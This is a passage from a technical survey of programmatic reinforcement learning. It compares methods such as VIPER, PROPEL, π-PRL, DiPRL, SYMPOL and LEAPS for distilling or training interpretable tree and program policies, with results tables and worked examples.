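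When a teacher outputs only a probability for each action, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability in place of Q. If a teacher with two actions picks one with 98% probability, the gap between the two logarithms is about 3.9. If the split is 51 to 49, the gap is 0.04. The weight then measures the teacher's confidence, which can be high even when the choice of action hardly matters.

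### Tree sizes and returns

| Task | Teacher's return | Tree's return | Nodes in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 21 | 21 | 769 |
| Toy Pong (one paddle, against a wall) | 250 | 250 | 31 |
| Cart-pole | 200 | 200 | 3 |
| Half-cheetah (a simulated running robot) | 4,189 | 4,014 | 9,757 |

The first three returns are the highest possible. In Atari Pong, the network played from the screen image, while the tree received the position and motion of the ball and paddle as numbers, so it didn't have to learn to extract them from the image. The cart-pole result compares well with that of the programs of Verma and colleagues, which fell short of their teacher on a similar task, but a task that a single test can solve must be very easy.

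Decision trees are bad at representing smoothly varying controllers, such as the one for the half-cheetah robot, whose joints take continuous forces. Each leaf can only hold a fixed value for each joint, so the tree has to approximate the controller in steps. It took about 4,900 leaves to get within 4% of the network. A later section covers whether anyone can read a tree that large.

Bastani and colleagues also ran plain DAgger on Atari Pong with maximum tree depths from 4 to 16, and recorded the smallest tree that reached each score.

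| Score in Pong | VIPER | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (an even match) | 31 nodes | 127 nodes |
| 20 | 127 nodes | 3,459 nodes |
| 21 (a perfect game) | 769 nodes | 7,967 nodes |

They attribute the difference to accuracy on critical states. Raising VIPER's own score from 20 to 21 required a tree with six times as many nodes.

### Trees for several agents

*MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extended VIPER to teams of agents. Its simpler method, IVIPER, trains one agent's tree while the neural teachers control all the other agents. Each tree therefore trains with better teammates than it will have in the end, when every agent uses a tree.

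The second method, MAVIPER, trains the trees together. It collects data by running all the current trees at once, and weights each state by how much an agent would lose by taking its worst action, averaged over what the other agents might do. It then grows the trees in turn, one level at a time. Before each new level, MAVIPER predicts which agents' finished trees will match their teachers in each recorded state. It drops the states where too few will, because one agent's correct move may help little if its teammates get theirs wrong. Milani and colleagues limited the trees to a depth of 6.

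Chen and colleagues later simplified this with HYDRAVIPER. It averages the Q-values over the team, weights each state by how much value the team would lose by taking its worst joint action, and then trains each tree separately on the shared sample. The researchers compared all three methods using trees of depth 4. Lower numbers in the table are better.

| Task | Neural teachers | IVIPER | MAVIPER | HYDRAVIPER |
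|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three agents covering three targets (penalty) | 122.7 | 160.9 | 144.4 | 144.5 |
| Three traffic lights in Cologne (queue length) | 18.9 | 22.1 | 25.9 | 16.7 |
| Seven traffic lights in Ingolstadt (queue length) | 23.0 | 21.5 | 24.3 | 19.8 |

Coordination clearly helped on the first task, where HYDRAVIPER matched MAVIPER's performance in 206 seconds instead of 21,189. But on the simulated traffic lights, MAVIPER's trees did worse than trees trained separately. HYDRAVIPER's trees beat their teachers in Ingolstadt by more than the margin of error, though in Cologne the margins overlap. A student can outperform its teacher because these methods choose among the trees from 100 rounds by measured performance rather than by how well they imitate the teacher.

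### INTERPRETER and oblique trees

In Pong, a player mostly needs to know whether the ball is above or below the paddle, which means comparing two numbers. An ordinary decision tree compares only one number at a time with a constant, so it has to approximate the diagonal boundary with a staircase of tests, such as checking whether the ball is below 50 and, if it is, whether the paddle is also below 50.

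Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this by using oblique tests, which involve more than one feature. Their method, INTERPRETER, works as follows:

1. Remove features that never change, such as the horizontal position of the paddles in Pong. In the game Seaquest this reduces 172 features to 54.
2. Add the difference between every pair of remaining features as a new feature. Twenty features give 190 differences.
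3. Run ten rounds of DAgger, or of Q-DAgger if the teacher has Q-values and the actions are discrete, with 10,000 steps per round. CART fits each tree, with a cap on the number of leaves.
4. Turn the best tree into a Python program of nested `if` statements, and merge redundant branches.

CART needs no change, since a difference is just another column of data. The output is ordinary code that a person can edit.

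Given the coordinates of the objects on the screen, these programs matched or beat their teachers on six of eight Atari games with at most 64 nodes. No tree without oblique tests came close to the teacher, even with many nodes. The programs also matched the teachers on half-cheetah and on a swimming robot, but failed on two robots that have to keep their balance, Walker2d and Hopper.

The half-cheetah result looks remarkable next to VIPER's 9,757 nodes, but a later attempt did much worse. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, distilled trees with up to 1,024 leaves using what they describe as INTERPRETER's method. Their half-cheetah tree scored 5,023 against the teacher's 8,898, and their Walker2d tree scored 1,815 against 3,917. They say they fitted the trees to data the teacher had generated, which suggests they left out DAgger's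 corrections. That could explain much of the gap.

Ringer and Tokic then shrank their trees by removing the nodes that the policy visited least often. They found that some rarely visited nodes were crucial to the return, much like $s_{-8}$ in the example above, so their algorithm reruns the policy after each cut and rejects any cut that lowers the return too much. On a version of Lunar Lander, where the task is to land a small spacecraft, this shrank one tree from 1,024 leaves to 32 and lowered its return from 237 to 206.

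### Does the weighting help?

Later experiments have mostly failed to reproduce VIPER's advantage over DAgger. On the original Atari Pong, Kohler and colleagues found that trees of equal size did equally well with either method. The two methods also reached similar values of the loss that Q-DAgger is meant to reduce. Kohler and colleagues offer three possible reasons: their teacher's Q-values may have been poor, oblique tests may make the weighting unnecessary, and they limited the number of leaves, whereas Bastani and colleagues had limited depth. The last could account for part of the tenfold difference in 2018, because a limit on depth alone lets CART keep splitting until each leaf is pure, and resampling by weight gives it fewer distinct states to split.

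Marton and colleagues compared the two methods at depths 5 and 8, over 25 trials, alongside SYMPOL, their own method for training a tree directly with gradients. The DAgger column shows a method they consider a version of DAgger.

| Task | DAgger, depth 5 / 8 | VIPER, depth 5 / 8 | SYMPOL | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 446 / 476 | 457 / 480 | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −97 / −75 | −77 / −75 | −80 | −72 |
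| Lunar Lander | −197 / −150 | −200 / −169 | −57 | 241 |

VIPER visibly leads only on Acrobot at depth 5. On CartPole it falls short of the perfect score from 2018. Marton and colleagues attribute the difference to the earlier version of the task, which ended after 200 steps instead of 500 and had less randomness.

The largest comparison gives the weighting some support. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) fitted roughly 40,000 small policies, including trees, linear formulas and tiny networks, to existing networks. DAgger clearly beat plain copying of the teacher's runs. Q-DAgger did best on four Atari games, where the teachers were deep Q-networks and therefore had real Q-values. That would fit the first of the three explanations from 2024, but the Atari tests included only five repetitions of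 each method. Trees were also the strongest type of policy on those games, while small networks did best on the classic control tasks.

VIPER remains a strong baseline. In July 2026, Garrido-Merchán compared an adapted version of VIPER on CartPole with lists of logical rules, which were also extracted from a neural teacher. The rules did not outperform the adapted VIPER in any of the 15 trials.

Another criticism applies to both DAgger and VIPER. Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues (2025), in *SPOT*, argue that a small tree may use its few splits to copy details of the teacher's behaviour that aren't needed for a high return. The best small tree may behave quite differently from the network, and no weighting of the teacher's labels will lead to it. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) reports that a method that doesn't use imitation significantly outperforms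 VIPER when trees are small. The CartPole results fit this pattern, since SYMPOL's trees averaged 39 nodes and balanced the pole for all 500 steps, while the imitation trees of depth 8 had 315 nodes and averaged 476 steps. Results on Lunar Lander suggest that a larger tree can make up for the disadvantage of imitation. SYMPOL's small trees failed there, but Ringer and Tokic's imitation tree, with up to 1,024 leaves, averaged 233 and beat its teacher's average of 149.

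## 2019 to 2026: Training programs with gradients

NDPS and VIPER both imitate a network that finished training before the search for a program began. That training does not account for the policy language, so the network may learn behaviour that no program in the language can copy (the representation gap). From 2019 onwards, several groups tried to avoid this gap by using gradients to train either the program itself or a network that stays close to the program.

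### When the closest copy is a bad program

Suppose a car is heading for a post in the middle of the road. It starts slightly to the left of the post in half of the runs and slightly to the right in the other half. It can steer anywhere from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right), and it misses the post if it steers by at least 0.5 in either direction. The teacher passes the post on the nearer side, so it steers −1 when the car starts on the left and 1 when it starts on the right. Each program in the policy language is a single constant steering value.

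| Program | Squared difference from the teacher, left approach | Right approach | Average | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 4 | 2 | misses the post |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | hits the post |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 | misses the post |

No program gets the average difference below 1, so the gap here is 1. The closest copy drives straight into the post every time. The language contains good programs, but they score worse on imitation.

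In *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Without Oracles*, Qiu and Zhu (2022) describe a neural teacher that steered a four-legged robot through a maze with three possible goals and reached one more reliably than the others. The program that imitated the teacher exaggerated this bias. When the goal was at (12, 0), the robot sometimes walked to a point near (6, −6) instead.

A richer language can narrow the gap. Orfanos and Lelis (2023), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks*, ran VIPER on simulated robots with ordinary trees and with trees whose leaves hold linear formulas instead of fixed actions. The linear formulas raised the average return from 771 to 4,600 on the two-legged Walker2d, but only from 1,763 to 3,485 on HalfCheetah, where methods without a teacher passed 10,000.

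### PROPEL: a teacher that moves with the program

In 2019 Verma and colleagues replaced the fixed teacher with one that changes along with the program. Their method, PROPEL, starts from some program π and repeats three steps:

1. Add a new neural network $f$ to the program, giving the mixed policy $h(s) = \pi(s) + \lambda f(s)$. The small number λ limits how far the network can move the program's actions.
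2. Train the network with a policy gradient algorithm, here DDPG, while the program stays fixed.
3. Treat the mixed policy as the teacher and fit a new program to it by imitation, with corrections in the style of DAgger. This program is the π of the next round.

In the car example, suppose the starting program steers 0.2 to the right and the network can change the steering by at most 0.4. The mixed policy can then steer up to 0.6 to the right, which is enough to avoid the post, but only 0.2 to the left, which isn't. Training therefore teaches it to pass on the right from both approaches, and a constant program can copy that exactly. If the starting program steers 0 instead, the mixed policy can't steer far enough to pass on either side, and PROPEL learns nothing.

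Verma and colleagues interpret the loop as an approximate form of mirror descent. The simplest version is projected gradient descent, which minimises a function over a restricted set by stepping downhill as if there were no restriction and then moving to the nearest permitted point. In this case the points are policies and the permitted ones are programs:

$$h_t = \pi_{t-1} - \eta\,\nabla J(\pi_{t-1}), \qquad \pi_t = \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi} \lVert \pi - h_t \rVert^2$$

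η is the step size, and $J$ is the expected total cost, so lower is better. Mirror descent also allows other measures of distance. In PROPEL, training the network replaces the gradient step, and imitation replaces the projection.

Both substitutes are inexact. Let β be the systematic error in the gradient, σ its random error (a standard deviation), and ε the distance between the program that imitation finds and the truly nearest one. After $T$ rounds with a suitable step size, the average cost of the programs exceeds that of the best program in the language by at most the order of

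$$\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{T} + \varepsilon} + \beta$$

Leaving constants aside, if σ = 1, ε = 0.01 and β = 0, the formula gives about 1.0 after one round and 0.14 after a hundred, and never falls below 0.1. Errors don't accumulate over successive rounds. The representation gap doesn't appear in the formula because the comparison is with the best program, not a neural teacher.

The proof assumes that $J$ is convex, meaning that the cost of the average of two policies is at most the average of their costs. The example of the car and the post violates this, because steering −1 and steering 1 both succeed but their average hits the post. The proof also treats the set of programs as convex, which Verma and colleagues justify by allowing random mixtures of programs. Part of the analysis also requires networks that can approximate any policy arbitrarily closely. Verma and colleagues note that, in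 the worst case, σ can grow exponentially with the length of a run. The theorem is a good reason to try the loop, but it can't be used to predict how well the loop will do on a race track.

Verma and colleagues tested two versions of PROPEL, one using the PID language of the 2018 experiments and one using regression trees, on five TORCS tracks with 25 random seeds each. The table gives median lap times in seconds and, in brackets, the share of runs that crashed.

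| Track | NDPS program | PROPEL program | VIPER tree | PROPEL tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track | 108.25 (24%) | 93.67 (4%) | 83.60 (24%) | 78.33 (4%) |
| E-Road | 126.80 (28%) | 119.17 (4%) | 87.53 (28%) | 79.39 (4%) |
| Aalborg | 163.25 (40%) | 147.28 (12%) | 110.57 (40%) | 109.83 (16%) |
| Ruudskogen | no median (68%) | 124.58 (16%) | no median (68%) | 118.80 (24%) |
| Alpine-2 | no median (92%) | 256.59 (16%) | no median (92%) | 236.01 (36%) |

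PROPEL's programs were 6% to 13% faster than NDPS's on the first three tracks and crashed far less often on all five. A published PROPEL program for the accelerator has the same structure as the NDPS program for Aalborg, with targets of 0.45 and 0.39 instead of 0.44 and 0.40. The improvement therefore seems to come more from better constants than from a new way to drive.

Much of the improvement in reliability probably comes from the starting point. PROPEL began with the hand-made PID controller, which never crashed, while NDPS and VIPER began with a DDPG network that often crashed. When Verma and colleagues started PROPEL from DDPG networks, it also failed on several tracks. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the benefit of the loop from the benefit of a safe first program. Qiu and Zhu later wrote their own version of PROPEL for simulated robots and found no significant improvement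 over NDPS.

### Training a mixture of program structures

Qiu and Zhu dispensed with the teacher. Their method, π-PRL, uses a grammar whose programs are chains of conditions:

```
E ::= C  |  if B then C else E
```

C is a controller, and B checks whether a weighted sum of the observations is above zero. Gradients can't pass through a strict `if`, so Qiu and Zhu blend the two branches:

$$\text{output} = \sigma(b)\,C + (1 - \sigma(b))\,E, \qquad \sigma(b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-b}}$$

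Here $b$ is the weighted sum in the condition. The method also replaces the choice between grammar rules with a blend. Wherever the grammar allows either a single controller or another `if`, the method computes both and averages them with trainable weights that add up to 1.

For example, suppose a condition evaluates to $b = 2$, so σ(b) is about 0.88, and its two branches set a throttle to 0.6 and 0.2. The soft `if` gives 0.88 × 0.6 + 0.12 × 0.2 ≈ 0.55. Suppose also that the alternative structure, a lone controller, sets the throttle to 0.4, and that the weights are 0.7 for the `if` and 0.3 for the lone controller. The final throttle is then 0.7 × 0.55 + 0.3 × 0.4 ≈ 0.51. A small change to any constant or weight shifts the final throttle slightly, so ordinary policy gradients can train all of them.

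Training alternates between adjusting the constants with the structure weights fixed and adjusting the structure weights with the constants fixed. When the return stops rising, the method works down from the top of the mixture, keeping the most likely rule at each point, and then trains the constants of the resulting program further. The computation needed to choose one action from the mixture grows exponentially with the mixture's depth, so Qiu and Zhu used depths of five to seven.

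The method's tests covered four tasks with ten random seeds. The programs could use skills such as "move up" or "jump". The table shows the robot's final distance from the goal as a share of its starting distance.

| Task | π-PRL program | Neural network | Program imitating the network | π-PRL program without ready-made skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, maze | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.87 |
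| Four-legged robot, random goal | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.95 |
| Half-cheetah, hurdles | 0.03 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Robot arm pushing an object | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.36 |

The programs trained without a teacher matched or beat the network, which used the same skills, and easily beat the programs that imitated the network. But each skill was a neural network trained in advance, so the program shows when the robot switches between moving up and moving right, and not how it walks. The last column shows how much these tasks depend on the skills.

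On three of the four tasks, searching over structures by training the mixture and then the extracted program took fewer simulation steps than training the same final structure from scratch. In the maze, the search took 8 million steps, compared with 4 million from scratch.

### What disappears when the mixture becomes one program

A reader wants one program with strict conditions. In the throttle example, keeping the more likely structure and making its `if` strict changes the throttle from 0.51 to 0.6. Training tuned the constants for the blend, so 0.6 may not be a good value.

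Marton and colleagues measured this loss on soft decision trees, an older kind of policy that blends its branches in a similar way. Converting these policies to strict trees lowered their score from a perfect 500 to 128 on CartPole, and from −310 to −1,343 on Pendulum, where the agent swings up a rod and balances it.

Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *DiPRL*, worked out what the loss from discarding structures depends on. Let $m$ be the total weight of the discarded structures. The change in return is

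$$J(\text{program}) - J(\text{mixture}) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,m\,(Q_{\text{keep}} - Q_{\text{del}})\,\big]$$

where $J$ now stands for the return, $Q_{\text{keep}}$ and $Q_{\text{del}}$ are the average values of acting as the kept and discarded structures would, and the average runs over the states that the extracted program visits. The loss is large when the discarded structures had a lot of weight and were doing useful work. Further training can't always recover it, because the surviving program may have too few branches for the task.

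DiPRL makes $m$ small before the conversion. It uses the same kind of mixture as π-PRL, and adds a penalty on the entropy of the structure weights,

$$H = -\sum_{d} p_d \log p_d$$

where $p_d$ is the weight of the structure with depth $d$. (In a grammar that only produces chains, the depth identifies the structure.) Two equally likely structures have an entropy of 0.69, while weights of 99% and 1% have an entropy of 0.06. DiPRL aims for a tenth of the maximum, about 0.18 for a depth limit of six. The strength of the penalty rises while the entropy is above this target and falls once it is below, so the mixture can explore early in training and has to settle later.

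The discarded weight is at most $1 - e^{-H}$, or about 16% when the entropy $H$ is at its target. This alone is a weak guarantee, since the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ equals 100 when γ = 0.99. In the experiments, the entropy mostly fell well below the target, to less than 0.5% of its maximum on eight of nine tasks and 2.4% on the other.

The next table shows π-PRL's results through the conversion, with DiPRL's for comparison, on tasks from Qiu and Zhu's work. Each number is the distance from the goal at the end of a run, averaged over three seeds.

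| Task | π-PRL mixture | After conversion | After further training | DiPRL program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, hurdles | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| Robot arm pushing an object | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Four-legged robot, random goal | 1.84 | 3.05 | 2.35 | 0.99 |
| Four-legged robot, maze | 2.79 | 6.29 | 4.43 | 1.76 |

Conversion lowered π-PRL's score on every task. On a MiniGrid task where the agent must fetch a key and open a door, the score fell from 0.63 to 0.32, then rose to 0.66 after further training, compared with 0.95 for DiPRL and 0.97 for a neural network. On Lunar Lander, π-PRL nearly matched DiPRL after further training, scoring 257 to DiPRL's 260, while the network scored 283.

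The penalty needs careful tuning. With a fixed strength of 0.01, the key-and-door score still fell from 0.62 to 0.13 on conversion. With a strength of 0.5, the score barely changed on conversion, but learning on Lunar Lander got worse. An entropy target of exactly zero lowered the key-and-door score to 0.61, probably because the mixture settled on a structure too early.

Entropy can't explain the whole drop in reward, though. On the hurdles task, π-PRL's mixture had already settled on almost a single structure, with an entropy of 0.4% of the maximum, but its reward still fell from 250 to −849 on conversion. Much of that drop must have come from the change from soft to strict conditions, which the entropy of the structure doesn't measure. This change also helps explain why π-PRL looks so much worse here than in 2022, when Qiu and Zhu's final programs kept their soft conditions.

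Hu and colleagues used only three seeds, and some results vary widely across them. On the robot tasks, they compared DiPRL with PPO, a standard policy gradient algorithm that had already done badly on such tasks in 2022, and left out the stronger network that Qiu and Zhu had used. The results support the claim that DiPRL is a better way to obtain a strict program, but they don't show that it matches the best networks on these robots.

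### SYMPOL: strict trees from the start

Marton and colleagues avoid the conversion. Their method, SYMPOL, acts with a strict decision tree throughout training, and each test in the tree compares one feature with a threshold. To make the tree trainable, they store a score and a threshold for every feature at every test, and the test uses the feature with the highest score.

To choose a branch, SYMPOL passes the difference between the feature and its threshold through the function σ and rounds the result to 0 or 1. It ignores the rounding when it computes the gradient, a method known as a straight-through estimator. If σ gives 0.51, the agent follows one branch completely, but the gradient is computed as if the tree blended 51% of that branch with 49% of the other. The gradient can therefore indicate which way to move the threshold even when a tiny move wouldn't change the action. It is only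 an approximate gradient of the strict tree's return, but the policy being updated is always the same one that chooses the actions.

To keep training stable, SYMPOL gathers more experience before each update as training goes on, up to 128 times the initial amount. Its critic, which estimates returns during training, is an ordinary neural network that the finished policy doesn't need.

Marton and colleagues divided the difference between training and final test scores by the typical spread of the scores. A result above 0.8 counts as large. The result was −0.02 for SYMPOL, 2.5 to 3.4 for trees that imitated a network, and 3.1 for soft trees after conversion.

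SYMPOL has no conversion loss, but its policy can still do worse than a neural network. On Pendulum, it scored −323, against −191 for a neural network and −854 for the better of the imitation trees. It beat the network, 0.953 to 0.760, on a grid task with lava, where most of the relevant facts are yes-or-no. Training took less than 30 seconds on average for a million steps, and the trees had about 50 nodes after pruning.

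SYMPOL scored only −57 on Lunar Lander, while DiPRL scored 260. The two experiments had different training budgets, but the languages also differ in an important way. A DiPRL condition can use a weighted combination of all the spacecraft's features, whereas each SYMPOL test uses only one.

### A small ReLU network is already a tree

Orfanos and Lelis noticed that an ordinary neural network can be rewritten as a policy with linear conditions and linear formulas, so such policies don't need a special training method. Most networks consist of units that compute a weighted sum $z$ of their inputs and output $\max(0, z)$, a function called ReLU. A unit is active if $z$ is positive, and otherwise it outputs zero. Once we know which units are active, the network reduces to a linear formula.

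Consider a network with two inputs, $x$ and $v$, and two hidden units:

$$z_1 = x - v, \qquad z_2 = x + v - 1, \qquad \text{output} = 2\max(0,z_1) - \max(0,z_2) + 0.5$$

Each unit is either active or inactive, which makes four cases, and each case is one leaf of a tree:

```
if x - v > 0
then if x + v - 1 > 0 then x - 3v + 1.5
                      else 2x - 2v + 0.5
else if x + v - 1 > 0 then 1.5 - x - v
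                      else 0.5
```

For $x = 1$ and $v = 0.5$, both units equal 0.5. The network outputs 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and the first leaf gives 1 − 1.5 + 1.5 = 1. Orfanos and Lelis prove that the tree and the network agree for every input, including in networks with several layers, so the conversion loses nothing.

Each additional unit adds another level of questions, so $n$ units give up to $2^n$ leaves. Six units give up to 64 leaves, and 32 units give up to about 4.3 billion. For the network that taught the first TORCS programs, which had three layers of 600 units, the limit is a number with 542 digits. Many combinations of answers can never occur. For example, with two inputs, 32 units in a single layer divide the plane with 32 lines into at most 529 regions. Orfanos and Lelis therefore run the network and keep only the branches that it uses. Their trees from 32 units still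 had between roughly 200 and 5,000 leaves. A pruned tree may also no longer match the network on inputs that didn't come up during those runs.

The practical method is to train a very small network as the policy, again with a large critic. A network with a single hidden unit solved the continuous version of MountainCar. The resulting program essentially accelerates left if the car is moving left, and right otherwise.

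The table compares average returns on harder tasks. NDPS is the only method in it that uses a teacher.

| Task | NDPS | π-PRL | Network with 6 units | Network with 32 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 3,672 | 5,178 | 4,797 | 5,238 |
| Hopper | 1,646 | 3,535 | 3,715 | 3,749 |
| Half-cheetah | 3,569 | 10,773 | 7,741 | 11,428 |
| Ant (four-legged robot) | 4,875 | 5,680 | 4,263 | 5,665 |
| Swimmer | 335 | 340 | 366 | 271 |
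| Bipedal Walker | 273 | 274 | 297 | 301 |

The six-unit networks and π-PRL did about equally well, with the networks ahead on five of the eight tasks that Orfanos and Lelis tried. But on the first four tasks in the table, the networks trained for 4 million steps and π-PRL for 3 million, and the two used different learning algorithms. Neither matched a full-sized network on half-cheetah, where Qiu and Zhu's neural teacher scored 14,627.

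These results weaken the case for specialised training methods in such languages. They also show that writing a policy as a program guarantees little about its readability, since any ReLU network is a program in this language if program size is unlimited. A six-unit policy may be readable, although each of its conditions can involve every sensor on the robot. Training can push many of the weights to zero, which makes networks with one hidden layer easier to read.

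### Scheduling programs without gradients

Gradients aren't always the better choice, even for a language that allows them. In *Scheduling That Speaks*, Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026) applied almost the same grammar as DiPRL to job-shop scheduling, in which a factory must run many jobs through several machines and finish the last job as early as possible. Their method, ProRL, searches for the structure by hill climbing and for the constants by Bayesian optimisation, which NDPS also used to fit constants.

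The actions are simple rules that factories already use, such as starting the shortest operation first (SPT), the job with the most work remaining (MWR) or the job with the fewest operations remaining (LOR). The conditions weigh five summary measures of the state of the factory. One program that ProRL found reads:

```
if 1.00 + 0.79*LD - 0.84*AM + 1.20*AO - 0.84*JD - 1.84*ST > 0 then MWR
else if -1.11 - 0.24*LD + 1.66*AM + 1.35*AO - 1.98*JD + 1.46*ST > 0 then LOR
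else SPT
```

AM is the share of machines that are available, and AO is the share of operations that are available. LD measures how evenly the load is spread over the machines, JD measures how evenly the remaining time is spread over the jobs, and ST measures the shortest remaining operations.

The only reward is the total finishing time at the end of a schedule, which gives a gradient method little information about which of many decisions mattered. ProRL needs only that final number. The table shows how much longer the schedules took than the best known ones on a standard set of benchmark problems.

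| Jobs × machines | Best single rule | Neural network choosing rules | ProRL, 100 trial schedules | ProRL, 10,000 trial schedules | Best other neural scheduler | Conventional solver, one hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 × 15 | 17.71% | 16.96% | 13.57% | 9.14% | 6.5% | 0.02% |
| 50 × 15 | 15.48% | 13.95% | 9.95% | 5.81% | 2.7% | 0.00% |
| 100 × 20 | 7.74% | 7.06% | 4.19% | 1.02% | 1.7% | 3.90% |

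With only 100 trial schedules, ProRL's programs beat a network that chose among the same rules and was given 10,000. On the largest problems, the longer ProRL search also beat the conventional solver. But Hu and colleagues trained a separate program for each problem, so these results measure how well ProRL searches for a good schedule for a known set of jobs, not whether one program would schedule new jobs equally well.

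### What each method requires

| Method | Teacher | Demands on the language | Who or what chooses the structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDPS, VIPER | a network trained in advance | an imitation method for it | search, guided by the teacher |
| PROPEL | a network retrained in every round | an imitation method for it | search, guided by the teacher |
| π-PRL, DiPRL | none | every part must have a soft version | gradients, up to a depth limit |
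| SYMPOL | none | decision trees with one feature per test | gradients, up to a depth limit |
| Small ReLU network | none | only `if` and linear formulas | the user, through the number of units |
| ProRL | none | a way to edit programs | hill climbing |

None of the policies in this table contain loops. Orfanos and Lelis point out that PROPEL could in principle work with a language that has them, because its gradients pass only through the network. For the other gradient methods, loops have no obvious differentiable version. Qiu and Zhu argue that a policy without loops can still produce repeated behavior, since the agent runs it again at every step and similar observations trigger similar actions. This works only when the observation is enough to determine the next action, so it fails on tasks such as Karel's TopOff, where the robot has to rely on its place in the program.

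## 2021 to 2024: Learned program spaces and the return to direct search

None of the policies in the last three sections contain loops, which many Karel tasks need. Carvalho (2024), in *Evaluating Search Spaces for Programmatic Policies in POMDPs*, gives a short example:

```
while (noMarkersPresent) { turnLeft ; move ; turnRight ; move }
```

If the robot starts facing right, each pass moves it one square up and one square right, so it climbs a staircase until it stands on a marker. The table shows one pass on stairs one square wide, with open space above them.

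| Next action | Front clear? | Left clear? | Right clear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| turnLeft | no | yes | no |
| move | yes | yes | no |
| turnRight | yes | yes | yes |
| move | yes | yes | yes |

The robot senses the same thing before each of its last two actions, but it has to turn first and then move. A decision tree gives one action per observation, so a robot following one either turns on the spot forever or walks off the stairs. The loop can produce a different action each time because execution has reached a different place in the program, as in TopOff. On StairClimber, a task of this kind, Trivedi and colleagues found that trees extracted with VIPER averaged a return of 0.02 out of 1.

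A sketch can refer to past readings, but a designer has to write a new one for each kind of task. Imitation needs a teacher that can do the task, but on CleanHouse, where the robot picks up ten markers around an apartment, no neural policy that Trivedi and colleagues trained scored above 0.01.

Trivedi and colleagues also tried training a recurrent network to write programs one token at a time, with the program's return as its reward. The network rarely wrote loops or conditions. They think this is because plain strings of actions earn some reward early in training, which steers the network away from other kinds of programs.

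LEAPS (Learning Embeddings for Latent Program Synthesis) first learns a latent program space, in which each vector decodes into a program. It then searches that space for a vector whose program earns a high return. The researchers hoped that a small step in this space would change the robot's behaviour only a little, whereas changing one token of a program often changes the behaviour a lot.

### Learning the space from random programs

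The first stage involves no task. A generator produces 50,000 different Karel programs by applying the grammar's rules at random. Wherever the grammar calls for a statement, the generator splits it into two statements 50% of the time, writes an action 20% of the time, and otherwise writes a loop or a condition. The programs have 17.9 tokens on average and 44 at most. Training uses 35,000 of the programs.

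These programs are the training data for a variational autoencoder. Its encoder network converts a program into a vector $z$ of 256 numbers, with some random noise added. Its decoder network generates a program from the vector, and a syntax checker blocks any token that the grammar forbids at that point. Training combines three losses.

The text loss rewards the decoder for reproducing the original program $\rho$:

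$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(\rho \mid z)\big] + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z \mid \rho)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)$$

The first part is small when the decoder gives the original text a high probability. The second part measures how much the distribution of the encoder's vectors differs from a standard bell curve around zero. Keeping the two close makes a vector drawn at random near zero likely to decode into something reasonable. The constant β, here 0.1, sets the balance between the two parts.

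A program's text alone is a poor guide to its behaviour. `repeat (2) { move }` and `move ; move` make the robot do the same thing but share few tokens. If the encoder receives one and the decoder outputs the other, the text loss is high, and this loss does not train the networks to place the two programs near each other.

The trace-matching loss addresses this by running the original and the decoded program from the same starting states and comparing their actions. The score is the number of steps before the first difference, divided by the length of the longer run. The two programs above score 1. If the decoder had written `move ; turnLeft`, the runs would agree on one step out of two, for a score of 0.5. A difference on the first step gives 0 even if all later actions agree. Because running a program isn't differentiable, LEAPS trains on this score by trial and error, making decoded programs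 more likely when they score well.

For the action-prediction loss, another network predicts which action the original program takes, given the vector and the robot's current state. This network is differentiable, so its errors directly train the encoder to store information about behaviour in the vector. After training, the network predicted 96.5% of actions correctly, but the later search doesn't use it.

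To test the losses, Trivedi and colleagues picked four programs that the networks had not trained on and searched each space for programs that behaved the same way. The highest possible score was 1.1, including a bonus of 0.1 for valid syntax.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Network that writes tokens directly | 0.56 |
| Text loss only | 0.67 |
| Text and trace matching | 0.72 |
| Text and action prediction | 0.75 |
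| All three losses | 0.84 |

Each loss seems to help, although the scores vary a lot between the five random seeds. However, trace matching, the loss designed for pairs like `repeat (2) { move }` and `move ; move`, had no visible effect on how well the space as a whole groups programs by behaviour. This was measured separately with a smoothness score, which compares distances between vectors with differences in behaviour. On unseen programs, the score was 0.22 with the text loss alone, still 0.22 with trace matching added, and 0.28 with action prediction added.

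### Searching with the cross-entropy method

In the second stage, LEAPS looks for a good program for a particular task using the cross-entropy method, which needs only the returns:

1. Start from a centre vector.
2. Add random noise to the centre to create a batch of new vectors, for example 64.
3. Decode each vector and run its program from ten random starting states.
4. Keep the best few vectors, for example the top 5%, and average them, giving more weight to those with higher returns. The average is the new centre.
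5. Return to step 2. Stop after ten perfect rounds in a row, or after 1,000 rounds.

In a batch of 64 vectors, the top 5% is three. If their programs earn 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4, their weights are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. In one search on StairClimber, a loop that runs until the robot stands on a marker first appeared among the best programs in round 11, and some version of it stayed among them until the end.

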